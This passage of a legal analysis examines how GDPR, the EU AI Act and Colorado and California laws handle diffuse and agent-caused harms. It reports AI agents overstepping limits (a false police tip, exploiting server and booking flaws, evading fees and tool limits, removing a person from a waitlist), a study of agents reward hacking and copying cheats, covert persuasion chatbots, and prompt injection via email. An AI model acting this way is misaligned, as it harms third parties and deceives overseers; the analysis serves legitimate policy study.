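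### The ban on manipulation

Article 22 of the GDPR normally does not apply here, whatever the size of the effect, because it covers only decisions, and a chatbot that answers a question does not make a decision about the user. The covert chatbot in the experiment comes closer to making one, since it chose its side based on each person's known opinion. But even if a court called that a decision, a shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale would hardly count as a significant effect.

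Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act avoids this problem because the decision that matters is the user's own. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain, the ban has four conditions:

1. A company markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
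4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group of persons, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies to general-purpose chatbots, and to providers as well as deployers, so it can cover upstream harm that Article 22 does not. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, are not binding, and the CJEU has the final say on what the ban means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

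A hidden instruction to argue against users' opinions would probably meet the second condition, since the Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert. The third is harder to meet because the Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour, beyond a "minor influence", and the average covert effect in the experiment was tiny. A company that set out to swing a vote could meet the third condition because of its aim, even if it largely failed, but significant harm would still have to be likely.

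Openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot has a substantial effect but will often be lawful, because the Commission excludes from the ban persuasion that is transparent, gives accurate information and leaves people free to make up their own minds. The ban also tends to miss covert persuasion, because its effect is weak. The ban is more likely to apply if a chatbot persuades people with false claims, but users who cannot recognise that the claims are false are unlikely to complain.

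Careless speech usually does not meet the second condition. The Commission says that a system that incidentally gives false information may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. This assumes that the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. It is unclear how that applies to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no particular intended purpose but may well be asked about medicines or ballot papers.

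### Harm that builds up or falls on groups

In its guidance on significant harm, the Commission says that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". But it also tells authorities to consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected, and "systemic, indirect adverse impacts".

These passages are easiest to reconcile if a serious harm becomes worse when it affects more people, but trivial harms to many people do not add up to a serious one. On that reading, an authority could compare *T* with the total effect on one person, but not with *n* × *e*. The Commission notes that psychological harm may accumulate over time, as when a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent. Months of affectionate messages might do much damage even if no single message would. The ban would still not cover the case of the ten million voters, because the effect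 on each is so slight.

There is a reasonable argument for a broader reading, because Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons" and an electorate could be such a group. A manipulated election result might then be a significant harm to the group even if no individual voter had suffered much. The Commission also accepts that individual harms may combine with broader harms to society, but it wants the ban interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments*, which examined the proposals that brought groups into the Act, criticised them for leaving "group" undefined and for not making clear how a group could obtain redress. The final Act does not define the term either, so the CJEU may have to.

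The original draft of the EU AI Act was narrower in most respects. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted that the draft's bans on manipulation might have little practical impact. They observed that harm can accumulate "without a single event tripping a threshold of seriousness". They also found the Commission's examples rather fantastical, such as an inaudible sound that kept lorry drivers driving for longer than was safe.

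| Criticism of the 2021 draft | Position under the final Act |
|---|---|
| It covered harm to an individual but not to a collective | The ban includes groups of persons, without defining them |
| It did not deal with harm that builds up gradually | The recitals include harm that accumulates over time |
| It applied only if someone intended to distort behaviour | An effect on behaviour is enough |
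| Vendors could avoid it by selling general-purpose systems for customers to adapt | Providers must guard against manipulation that they can reasonably foresee |

The promise about accumulation appears in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, not in the article itself. The draft referred to physical or psychological harm of any size. The final Act adds financial harm but requires all harm to be "significant". Legislators extended the ban to more kinds of victim but also raised the effect threshold, and for diffuse harm the higher threshold may well outweigh the extension.

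### Banning the technique instead

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes between the harmful outcomes of manipulation and the harm in the process itself. Manipulation bypasses a person's ability to think a question through, so on this view it wrongs that person even if it fails or does no further harm. Article 5 mainly addresses outcomes. A rule based on the process would apply to a chatbot with a hidden political instruction without anyone having to show that it changed votes.

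EU consumer law already works somewhat like this. It prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase, and the Commission confirms that it does not require significant harm. If a chatbot misled users to sell them a particular pension, the seller could break the law even if each customer lost only a few pounds. But the rule concerns commercial decisions, so it would not cover a chatbot that misled users about a ballot measure. EU rules on political advertising and the duties of the largest platforms may fill some of that gap. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested another alternative to a harm test, a standard based on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate, which Canada uses in its privacy law.

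A process rule is also difficult to apply, because it has to separate manipulation from the ordinary choices of emphasis in any answer. Hidden instructions are at least detectable. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political. At the rate in their experiment, a thousand ordinary conversations would contain about 34 mentions of basic income, and an auditor could compare that with the rate before the instruction. Careless speech is harder to audit this way, because its errors need not favour any side and an auditor would have to know the right answer to each question.

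## AI agents that act on other people

A chatbot affects its users mainly through what it writes to them. An AI agent can also send emails, delete files and fill in forms, so it can affect people who have never used it and may not know it exists. Article 22 of the GDPR protects them against solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, but an agent may take dozens of small steps for every one that looks like a decision.

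### Automated actions outside Article 22

In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, guidance for organisations that process personal data with agents. According to the guidance, using an agent does not by itself trigger Article 22. For example, the AEPD sees no Article 22 decision when an employer has an agent find events online, summarise them, and send each employee the ones that match their declared interests, even though no human takes part.

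The AEPD repeats the three tests in the EU guidelines WP251 for the size of an effect, so an agent's decision must meet the same threshold as any other decision. Its discussion of Article 22 does not explain how to apply those tests to a series of actions.

In the AEPD's view, the controller designs human involvement by choosing which actions the agent may take unsupervised and where a person must step in. The possible measures it lists include checkpoints for human intervention, approval by a second person, and hard limits on the number of steps. It also warns against shifting all responsibility to a human supervisor, and against automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes. On this view, someone who approves an agent's goal but never sees the steps has probably not been involved in any of the decisions.

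Some of an agent's actions put people at risk but fall outside Article 22. The AEPD calls these "other automated actions" and gives the example of an agent that sends information by email or file transfer, which may expose confidential data. Controllers must include such actions in their risk management and, in particular, design the system so that some of the actions are reversible. These duties apply even if no single action has a significant effect, but the person affected gets no right to human review or to contest the action.

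It is sensible to ask that an agent's actions be reversible, because reversibility is easier to judge in advance than the size of an effect. A landlord may not know which old email a tenant will need, but can easily have the agent archive emails for 90 days before deleting them. Archiving does not help when the agent has sent an email and someone has already read it.

The AEPD is also concerned about errors that build on each other. An agent may store its own output in long-term memory and use it later as input, which can reinforce a mistake. The AEPD warns that when several agents interact, such loops can repeat a biased decision thousands of times before anyone detects it.

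Errors accumulate even without a loop. If each step of a task has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that a 50-step task contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

### The UK regulator's report

In January 2026, the ICO published a report on agentic AI that used four scenarios to explore how organisations might adopt agents over the next two to five years. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO did not intend the report as guidance. The ICO also promised to update its guidance on automated decisions, and published a draft update that March.

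Both regulators hold organisations responsible for their agents. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO reasons that an agent has no legal personality, so the organisation that deploys it must comply with the law however independently the agent acts.

The AEPD emphasises that much of what agents do involves no Article 22 decision, while the ICO, according to Wired-Gov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI*, expects agents to automate more complex decisions and so bring more decisions under the stricter rules. Both can be right, since an agent that takes over a whole job will make a greater number of significant decisions and also perform far more minor actions around them.

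The ICO also expects it to become harder to tell who the controller is when several companies supply parts of an agent. The AEPD suggests asking what role each company would have if a person did the same work. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's bill to an insurer, the insurer is a controller in its own right, just as it would be if a clerk had sent the bill.

### A landlord's inbox

Suppose a company that rents out 200 flats tells an AI agent to clear its inbox. Overnight, the agent reads the messages, ranks 15 repair requests by urgency and emails a contractor about the top ten. It also deletes a thread about a deposit dispute that looks settled and rejects an applicant for a vacant flat. The company gets a one-line summary in the morning.

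Every step involved personal data, and no human reviewed any of them. The remaining questions are whether each step was a decision about someone and how much it affected that person.

| Step | Was it a decision about a person? | How large is the effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the messages | No | None by itself | No |
| Ranks the repair requests | Arguably, if the contractor follows the ranking | From trivial to serious | Only for the worst delays |
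| Deletes a thread | Doubtful | Serious if it contained something important | Probably not |
| Emails the contractor | Doubtful | Usually slight | Probably not |
| Declines the applicant | Yes | Probably significant | Probably |

The ranking resembles SCHUFA's credit score because the contractor draws strongly on it, taking the jobs in the agent's order. Waiting two weeks for a dripping tap to be fixed is not a significant effect, but two weeks without a boiler in January probably is. The same ranking can therefore meet the threshold for one tenant and not for another.

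The deletion is a difficult case because the agent made a choice about an email, and not obviously about the tenant who wrote it. If the thread contained the landlord's only record of a promise to return the deposit, the tenant would still have a legal right to the money but might find it harder to enforce. A court could reasonably say that losing evidence is not a legal effect.

The email to the contractor is close to the AEPD's example. It might include a tenant's phone number and mention that she is away until the 14th. That will normally do no harm, but a stranger would then know when the flat is empty.

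The applicant has the strongest claim, because the agent refused a particular person a home. The landlord might argue that the agent only applied a fixed rule, such as a ban on pets, so the refusal was not a separate decision, just as the rejected payment card in the ICO's draft was not. That defence fails if the agent assessed the applicant's references itself.

A security rule would probably have prevented most of this. The AEPD endorses a "Rule of 2" as a minimum, under which an agent should not do all of the following without human supervision:

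- process input that nobody has checked;
- have access to sensitive information;
- take actions automatically.

The landlord's agent does all of them. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to forward the tenants' bank details, and it might follow them. The landlord could comply with the rule by having an employee approve every deletion and outgoing email. The rule applies regardless of how the agent affects people, but it is designed for security and would do little about unfairness. For example, an agent that only ranked repairs could comply and still put the same tenants last every week.

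### Is the whole run one decision?

Article 22 concerns the effect on one person ("him or her"), so a court could not combine the applicant's loss of a flat with the delay to a tenant's repair. Treating the agent's whole run as one decision would help only a person affected by several of its steps.

Suppose a tenant had reported her broken boiler in the same thread as the argument about her deposit. The agent ranks her repair 14th, sends the contractor only the first ten jobs, and then deletes the thread. The low ranking alone would have cost her a week, because the landlord would have dealt with the remaining requests the following week. The deletion alone would have cost her nothing if the contractor had already had the job. Together, they leave her without heating until she complains again. With *e*₁ for the effect of the ranking and *e*₂ for that of the deletion, the combined effect *E*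 satisfies

*E* > *e*₁ + *e*₂.

Adding up the steps, which works for an underpaid driver, would therefore understate her loss.

The courts in the driver and shadow-ban cases were willing to consider a total effect if one controller had caused it through one measure. The landlord is clearly one controller, but the measure is harder to identify. The agent's run is a better candidate than the instruction to clear the inbox, which came from a human and concerned nobody in particular. The CJEU's worry in *SCHUFA* about divided decisions also applies here, because an agent divides up work automatically.

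The objection is that the tenant lost her heating by accident. If a human assistant had mislaid her letter, people would call it carelessness, and few would say the assistant had decided to leave her without a boiler. The objection seems right in her case, but it is less persuasive when the steps all lead to one outcome for one person, as when an agent collects an applicant's references, scores them and sends the refusal. A court should probably treat those steps together as a single decision, even if none of them would count as a decision on its own.

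Either way, the tenant would need to find out what happened. The AEPD notes that an agent's logs contain data about the people it deals with, and requires controllers to design these systems so that people can exercise their rights. Such a log could help her as much as X's internal records helped Mekić.

### A false murder tip and a gym waitlist

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip through the page's police form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

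According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

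The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

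Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, describes an incident outside a laboratory in which an Australian asked an agent running on Claude to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which the user had not asked it to do.

None of these incidents happened in the EU, but the table shows how Article 22 would probably have applied if they had.

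| Incident | Would Article 22 have applied? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | No | No decision about an identifiable person |
| Commands run on a server | No | No decision about a person |
| Restricted data obtained | No | No decision about a person |
| Limits on a web tool evaded | No | No decision about a person |
| Person removed from a gym waitlist | Probably not | Effect too slight, and the user was acting privately |

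Other effect-based rules would not have helped much. US state laws on consequential decisions cover fields such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, and none of these incidents involved a decision of that kind. The false tip was deceptive, and the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation includes harm to someone other than the person deceived. But the tip did not change what the police did, and it was unlikely to cause significant harm because it was vague and named no suspect.

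The thresholds are hard to fault for this, since the known effects on individuals were slight. But if the false tip had named a neighbour and the police had questioned him, the effect on him would have been serious. Article 22 would still not have applied, because a police officer would have decided to question him.

### One harmful action in 10,000 tasks

An agent that is harmless almost every time can still do a lot of damage if enough people use it. Suppose agents take one harmful action in every 10,000 tasks, and people give them 10 million tasks a day. The expected number of harmful actions is

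10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 a day,

or 365,000 a year.

The harm from the misleading pension answers was diffuse, with everyone losing a little. Here, one task in 10,000 may do a great deal of harm while the rest do none. If each harmful action costs someone £1,000, the invented value of *T*, the average loss is only 10p per task. A firm that assessed its agent by the average effect would find nothing to worry about, although 1,000 people a day would suffer a loss large enough to count.

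An effect-based threshold can therefore cover each of these harms once it has happened. But a controller has to put the safeguards in place beforehand, when nobody knows which task will go wrong. The ICO's advice for frozen bank accounts is to give everyone the safeguards, which would take a lot of staff time here. If a person spent one minute checking each task, 10 million tasks a day would take about 167,000 hours, or nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Having people check only actions that are hard to reverse is more realistic.

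The harm is also hard for any one user to see. A landlord who gives the agent 20 tasks a day can expect a harmful action once every 500 days and will probably regard it as a freak accident. It would take 500,000 such landlords to produce the 1,000 harmful actions a day, and perhaps only the developer could notice the pattern.

The landlord could not discover the rate by testing either. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a harmful action, which takes more than four years at 20 tasks a day.

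The rate at which AI agents gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in ordinary use is unknown, and published figures vary widely depending on which records they count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of the company's models' activity found four incidents in which Claude had gained such access. That is about one in 120 million, but most of those records showed no sign of internet access. An earlier search, limited to cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude could have got online, found three of the four incidents in about 141,000 records, or about one in 47,000.

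The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had set the model a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, so a landlord's email agent should take such actions much less often. At 10 million tasks a day, a rate of one in 120 million would mean an incident every 12 days, and a rate of one in 47,000 would mean about 210 a day.

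### Agents that copy each other

The arithmetic above uses a fixed rate, but an agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents, counted once for each round they took part in.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

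Some agents worked alone, and others could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The figures below come from several experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
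| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. In teams that started with an empty record, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents not given it.

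Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

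Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence that some agents copy rule-breaking, but weak evidence of how often this happens at work.

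The results only partly support the AEPD's concern about memory. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared.

Suppose the landlord now has a team of agents that close repair requests, and the software accepts a request as closed once an agent has filled in a form. One agent marks a broken boiler as repaired, and the others can see that the system accepted this. If Vaid's rates applied, out of 1,000 repairs that the agents could not arrange, agents working alone would falsely close about 70, while agents that had seen the accepted closure would falsely close about 940. A landlord who had tested only one agent at a time would not have seen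 this increase.

Article 22 might cover the tenants left without heating, since the landlord is the only controller and no human was involved. But human review would correct only one closure at a time. In Vaid's experiment, 68 per cent of agents still copied a cheat after its acceptance was reversed. Vaid recommends accepting work only if it passes tests the agents cannot see. For the landlord, this could mean asking tenants whether their boiler works.

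### The duties that controllers already have

One can reply that agents create no gap in the law, because whoever uses an agent to process personal data remains the controller. The GDPR's general duties, such as keeping data secure and managing risks to people, still apply below the threshold. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, lists the user's continuing responsibility first among the points in the ICO's report.

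The reply works well for the landlord's inbox, where the general duties provide remedies that Article 22 probably does not. The tenant with the broken boiler can complain that the landlord failed to protect her messages from accidental deletion, without having to prove that the agent made a decision about her. Telling the contractor how long another tenant would be away probably breached the duty to share no more data than necessary, because the contractor did not need to know.

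The GDPR's duties on controllers are less effective against rare events. The GDPR ties a controller's precautions to the likelihood and severity of the risk, and the AEPD accepts that not every use of an agent requires a formal impact assessment. A landlord who expects one accident in 500 days can reasonably take modest precautions, but if half a million landlords do the same, 1,000 people a day will still be harmed. The agent's developer could reduce the accident rate for all of them, but it will often be only a processor of the landlords' data, or have no role in processing it.

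Some agents have no controller with these duties. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, which probably includes booking a gym class, and the AEPD left domestic use out of its guidance. The gym must keep its booking system secure, but it never chose to use an agent. The GDPR also largely does not apply when an agent breaks into a server or avoids a fee without involving personal data, although other laws may apply.

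Responsibility also does little good if nobody notices the harm. Anthropic had records of its model's actions and staff who study such behaviour, yet it took about two months to report the false tip. A landlord who reads a one-line summary each morning is unlikely to do better, and a declined applicant may never suspect that software sent the refusal.

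## Colorado and California laws on consequential decisions

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado landlord who uses software to help decide to turn down an applicant will normally have to tell the applicant within 30 days that software was involved. California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day. Both states limit their rules to decisions in listed fields such as housing, jobs, credit and health care. Colorado calls these decisions "consequential", and California calls them "significant".

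Refusing an applicant a flat counts as a consequential decision in both states because both laws list housing. The applicant does not have to show that the refusal was as serious as a legal effect, as Article 22 of the GDPR may require. It is harder to define how much the software must contribute to the decision, and both states settled on narrower definitions than they first planned.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

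Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. The law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) defines a substantial factor as one that assists in making a decision and "is capable of altering the outcome". A decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to a listed service or on the terms of that service. This wording is close to the GDPR's.

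Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment of a protected group or unlawful impact on it. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. These assessments cover everyone the system affects, so they might reveal a small bias against older applicants that no single applicant could notice.

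The 2024 Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it.

### The 2026 replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies to automated tools that process personal data and materially influence a consequential decision. The two main definitions are:

- **Materially influence.** The tool's output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision" (de minimis means too small to matter). It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying".
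- **Consequential decision.** This is "a decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates to the person's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for" a listed field. The fields are education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

The 2024 test required only that the output could have changed the outcome, while the new test requires that it did affect the outcome. An actual effect is harder to prove because nobody sees the decision the landlord would have made without the software.

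The size of the effect on the person still matters in two ways. A worse price or other term makes a decision consequential only if it is reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" someone's access. And people can ask for an explanation or a review only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or a material cut in pay. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) includes the example of a tenant who has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because of a risk score. An extra month's rent is evidently enough, but an extra $10 a month probably is not, even if 50,000 tenants paid it and together lost $6 million a year.

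The Act does not cover other people, however badly a decision affects them. It excludes content moderation, so a politician in Vandendriessche's position could not use it against a shadow ban. It also excludes fraud prevention, so it probably would not help someone whose bank froze their account on suspicion of fraud. It covers work only if the work creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out ride-hailing drivers who work as independent contractors.

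According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act also removed several duties, including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

| | Dropped from the 2024 Act | Required by the 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Tell deployers about intended uses, known risks and types of training data; give instructions for use and human review; announce material updates; keep records for three years |
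| Deployers | Reasonable care; risk-management programme; impact assessments; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Give notice before use, if only by a public posting; explain the decision and the software's role after an adverse outcome; let people correct their data; offer human review where "commercially reasonable"; keep records for three years |

The duties that legislators dropped were the best suited to finding diffuse and upstream harm, because they required firms to consider how a system affected everyone. The remaining duties to consumers mostly help individuals after a refusal. A rejected tenant may learn that her risk score was 82 out of 100, but not that the model scores everyone over age 50 a few points too high.

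The new Act is more useful against suppliers in discrimination cases. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and divides the fault between them. It also voids most contract terms that would make one firm pay for the other's discrimination. These rules would help a claimant like Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday. However, a developer is liable only if its customer used the software in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

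Only the attorney general can enforce the duties in the table. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a problem before taking enforcement action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the office will probably depend on complaints, which people rarely make about harms they cannot see.

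### How much influence is material?

The Act lets the attorney general, Phil Weiser, clarify what "materially influence" means. In August, the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two versions of the definition in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the broader version, a factor is too small to matter only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Under the narrower version, a factor may also be too small if other, independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

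Suppose a landlord gives each applicant up to 90 points for income and references, adds up to 10 points from an AI model, and accepts anyone with at least 70. Applicants who get 70 or more for income and references will be accepted however many points the model adds, and those with fewer than 60 will be rejected. If 150 out of 1,000 applicants fall in between, the model's score determines whether those 150 are accepted.

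The broader version would cover them, since ten points are not trivial to someone who is five short. Under the narrower version, the landlord can argue that income and references carried nine times as much weight. That argument is weak when an applicant missed by one point, but the wording allows it. A credit agency could argue the same about a score that raises the chance of refusal by three percentage points, even if the score causes 30,000 extra refusals across the market.

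Both versions presume that a score or recommendation materially influenced the decision if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker saw it or used it for screening, and it matches the outcome. The deployer can then produce evidence to the contrary, such as proof that a manager independently reviewed other substantial information.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. He is right that a match proves little. If a landlord rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants, and a model independently recommends rejecting 80 per cent, about 640 of the landlord's rejections will match the model's by chance. If the landlord looked at the scores, the rules would presume that the model influenced all 640. But only the landlord can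 keep a record of how each decision was made, so it seems fair to make the landlord produce the evidence.

Crenshaw reports that the department chose the narrower version in an interim draft dated 6 October. That choice would make it easier for a business to fall outside the Act. Under that version, a factor is too small to matter if it is not a "substantial factor", the same phrase the 2024 Act used for almost anything capable of changing the outcome.

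The public hearing took place on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked for changes and complained about how little time they had to comply. The attorney general must adopt the required rules by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the date the first obligations take effect. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

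### California's "substantially replace" test

The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its rules on consequential decisions in September 2025, under the state's consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's law in *A view from DC*. California's rules cover financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. They apply when a business provides or denies one of these services, whereas Colorado's law also covers some decisions about price and other terms. California's separate law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, has different triggers.

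The larger difference is in how much the software has to do. California's rules apply only if a tool replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it along with any other relevant information;
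- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

California's threshold is close to the "solely automated" condition in Article 22. If a manager carefully reads every file, the process falls outside the California rules, but Colorado's Act might still cover it if the score affected the outcome. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" than California's and asked the attorney general to raise it. It also wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

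When California's rules apply, they give people more rights than Colorado's. A business must tell people beforehand how the tool works, and must let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some tools that only assess whether an applicant can do a job or a course, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado has no opt-out and requires human review only after an adverse outcome.

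### Triggers that California dropped

The agency's formal proposal of November 2024 was much broader. It covered tools that substantially helped a human to decide, as well as some profiling and model training that involved no significant decision about anybody. In May 2025 the agency removed these uses from the rules on notice, opt-outs and access. It kept some of them in the rules on risk assessments, which require a business to weigh the benefits of processing personal data against the risks to people's privacy before the processing begins.

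| Trigger in the 2024 draft | Notice, opt-out and access rules | Risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Kept, with a shorter list of fields | Kept |
| Profiling workers, job applicants or students through systematic observation | Cut | Kept |
| Profiling people in public places | Cut | Kept only for sensitive locations, such as clinics |
| Behavioural advertising | Cut | Kept only if the business sells personal data or shares it for advertising across different websites and services |
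| Training certain models on personal data | Cut | Kept for models intended for significant decisions, and for some that identify or profile people physically |

The change on training matters most for general-purpose models. The 2024 draft would have required risk assessments for training models capable of certain uses, and it expressly included generative models. Under the final rule, the requirement depends on how the business intends to use the model or allows others to use it. A developer that trains a chatbot on personal data can therefore avoid this trigger if it does not intend or permit anyone to use the chatbot for significant decisions, although another trigger may apply if the data are sensitive.

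The profiling still covered is closer to cumulative harm. An employer that constantly monitors its staff to infer how well they perform has to assess the risks, even if no single observation leads to a decision. But the assessment doesn't give employees the right to see or contest anything.

### Why legislators narrowed the laws

Businesses that opposed the rules most often cited cost. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, Colorado's new Act followed several years of negotiations between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups that worried about the cost of the 2024 version. Many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom raised similar concerns about the state privacy agency's draft rules in an April 2025 letter to the agency.

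Firms also wanted more certainty. A landlord can easily tell whether it sent a notice within 30 days, but not whether it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 60 per cent of older applicants and 50 per cent of equally qualified younger ones. The landlord would need about 385 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A landlord with 200 flats might take years to receive that many applications.

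This is a good argument for relieving small deployers of the duty, but a weaker one for relieving developers, who can test a model on thousands of invented applications before selling it. The 2024 Act already exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments. Legislators could have extended that exemption and kept the developers' duty, but they removed the duty for both.

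The 2024 Act also faced pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that criticised it as "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April 2026, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the Act, claiming among other things that it was too vague, burdened trade between states and denied people equal protection of the law (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

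The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention against a state's AI regulation. The department objected to requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups such as races or sexes. It also argued that the Act unlawfully exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

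Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. Governor Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks after the judge's order.

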